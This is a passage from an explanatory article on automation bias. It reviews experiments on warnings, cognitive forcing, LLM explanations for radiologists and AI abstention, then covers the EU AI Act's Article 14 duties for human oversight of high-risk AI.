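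In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples the AI got wrong, and equally mixed samples it got right. The last column again covers the samples the AI got wrong, but after the researchers had switched it off.

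| Information about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: none | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
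| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warned participants followed wrong advice less often, without making noticeably more errors when the AI was right. But when the general warning was repeated in the third experiment, it had almost no benefit while people were using the AI. Warned participants still made about eight times as many errors on the problem samples as people who worked alone.

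The warning may have done so little harm because the task was easy. Anyone who looked carefully could usually see which colour was more common, so a wary participant could reject the wrong advice and accept the rest. A radiologist with an ambiguous scan can't check the AI so easily, and a warning might lead them to reject both good and bad advice.

Vicente and Matute recommend telling people an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the group told "20% wrong" (13%) and the group told "80% correct" (20%) was not significant. Students told that 20% of the advice was wrong did differ clearly from students told nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

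Participants also kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after they stopped receiving its help. In the third experiment, unwarned participants made significantly more of these errors than people who had never had the AI's help (24% compared with 6%). Warned participants (15%) did not differ significantly from those who had never had help, and the researchers conclude that the warning protected them. But warned participants did not differ significantly from unwarned ones either, so the protection is uncertain.

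People can have a good idea of how often an AI makes mistakes and still not recognise one when it happens. At the end of the first experiment, students who had received no information about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average. This was closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, yet these students had followed the AI's wrong advice most often.

Warnings can also be misplaced. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

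### Making people think before they accept

Designers can make it harder to accept AI advice quickly, rather than telling people to be careful. The system might make people wait for the advice, ask for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. According to Mishra and colleagues, an influential 2021 test by Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

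The extra work matters because people do it on every case, including those where the AI is right. Suppose a forced check adds 30 seconds to each of the 200 scans a department reads in a day, or 100 minutes in total, and stops readers from accepting one in five of the AI's wrong answers.

| Scans on which the AI is wrong | Errors prevented per day | Extra time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 50 minutes |
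| 50% | 20 | 5 minutes |

The check could be very worthwhile in an experiment with many errors but hard to justify in a clinic. This assumes that it never leads anyone to reject correct advice, which is probably too generous. The veterinary radiologists who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong.

Forcing people to think may simply change how often they accept or object to an AI's output. In a study by Beck and colleagues, crowdworkers objected to fewer of an AI's figures, right or wrong, when objecting took more work. Making acceptance more work could lead people to object more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A department could reduce the drawbacks by requiring a check only when the AI is likely to be wrong, but it would need a reliable way to identify those cases.

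### Explanations

Explaining an AI's advice may not help people judge it better, though researchers have long hoped it would. According to Mishra and colleagues, an influential 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more advice whether or not it was correct. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

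In a used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants followed the AI more when they saw that its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and telling people what it means for the system's reliability.

Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose, which may be easier to check than a chart of influential factors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), tested three formats for GPT-4's output with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others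 received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Diagnosis with little explanation | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
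| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Correct diagnosis followed | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

The rates varied within these ranges depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. In the list format, GPT-4's diagnosis means the one it ranked first.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped them find the AI's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong diagnoses less often with the reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the brief format (bottom row). The reasoning did better than the brief format mainly because radiologists followed correct advice slightly more often with it, and correct advice was more common than wrong advice.

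Part of that advantage came from GPT-4 itself, which diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it had to reason step by step. Radiologists followed more than 90% of its correct diagnoses in this format, so the extra one could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points separating the two groups.

The researchers checked for this problem in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. Radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with little explanation. The second check is fairer but excludes the cases where the format most affected GPT-4's answers.

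The radiologists also probably weren't judging the quality of the reasoning. In the step-by-step group, they followed a correct diagnosis 91% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94% of the time when it contained errors. If they had examined the reasoning closely, the errors should have made them more hesitant.

The list protected radiologists least from wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look complete, so people stop considering others. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases, including three of the seven where the first diagnosis was wrong. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and on only four to seven of the 20, so a few especially tempting wrong answers could explain some of the difference between formats.

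An explanation seems most useful when it gives people something to verify. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could check a claim themselves than on whether an explanation was present. For example, a radiologist can check a note that "the mass is on the left side of the third image."

### AI that declines to answer

Another approach is to have the AI give bad advice less often. It can abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong and leave the case to the person.

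Suppose an AI would answer 85 of 100 cases correctly, but is set to withhold its answer on the 20 cases where its confidence scores are lowest, half of which it would have got wrong. Of the 80 answers it gives, 75 are right (94%), and the number of wrong answers falls from 15 to 5. Whether this helps depends on how well the expert does on the other 20 cases.

| Expert's accuracy on the 20 cases | Total right if the expert accepts every answer the AI gives |
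|---|---|
| AI never abstains | 85 |
| 70% | 89 |
| 50% | 85 |
| 40% | 83 |

Abstention helps here only if the expert is right on more than half of the cases the AI abstains from, because the AI would have been right on half of them. Those cases may be hard for everyone. The five remaining errors could also be the hardest to catch, because the AI is confident in those answers and the expert has learned that its answers are usually right.

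People also have to understand what it means when an AI flags nothing. If a system that marks suspicious areas on a scan leaves it unmarked, the radiologist needs to know whether the system found nothing suspicious or gave no assessment. Mistaking a missing assessment for a clear scan could cause an omission error.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react when an AI abstains from giving advice. In their personal finance experiment, one group received AI advice on every decision. The AI skipped some decisions for the other group, which was told that the advice was selective. The researchers chose the skipped decisions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference between the groups came from how people reacted to the abstention.

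Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes gave no recommendation, while those less confident in their expertise tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Fewer recommendations give people with firm opinions less to weigh, but people who find the decisions difficult have to decide alone and also work out why the AI gave no answer.

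Abstention also slowed the decline in acceptance over the session for self-described experts, and exploratory results suggest it made their decisions more accurate. A similar approach could help in hospitals. The researchers cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI advice because they found weighing it too demanding.

These results concern under-reliance. The advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention makes people better or worse at rejecting wrong advice. Accepting advice more readily would be harmful if the AI often failed to abstain when it should.

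### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its Article 14 concerns high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that provide these systems must enable the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

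- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene or stop it safely

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

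One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give companies an accepted way to show that they comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch between the causes of automation bias and the duty to make people aware of it, which falls on the provider. The provider controls the system's design and instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and accountability, which also affect the bias. The Act separately requires that organisation to choose competent overseers, but does not expressly require it to make them aware of the bias.

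Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue for a stronger reading that requires providers to take measures that make automation bias less likely. This reading would be hard to enforce, because a single decision rarely proves bias and the right answer is often unknown. It could also push providers to design systems that encourage overseers to reject AI output too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some additional human error to keep people in control.

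The evidence that awareness alone improves decisions is mixed at best. Vicente and Matute's warnings helped lay people in two experiments, but did little in the third while participants were using the AI. Vicente and Matute also cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which people followed wrong recommendations even though they had learned about the AI's limitations. Medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment knew that the alerts could be wrong and still missed many errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 20 hours of AI training did not prevent physicians from making errors. The traffic-light trial had a better result with professionals, but its physicians received a signal about each recommendation as well as a general reminder. None of these studies compared professionals who received only a warning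 with similar professionals who received no warning.

Article 14 requires more than awareness of automation bias when AI identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker would accept 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If the two work independently, both will accept only 9% of false matches, but also only 81% of true ones. If both defer to the same high confidence score from the AI, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the second check will add less protection.
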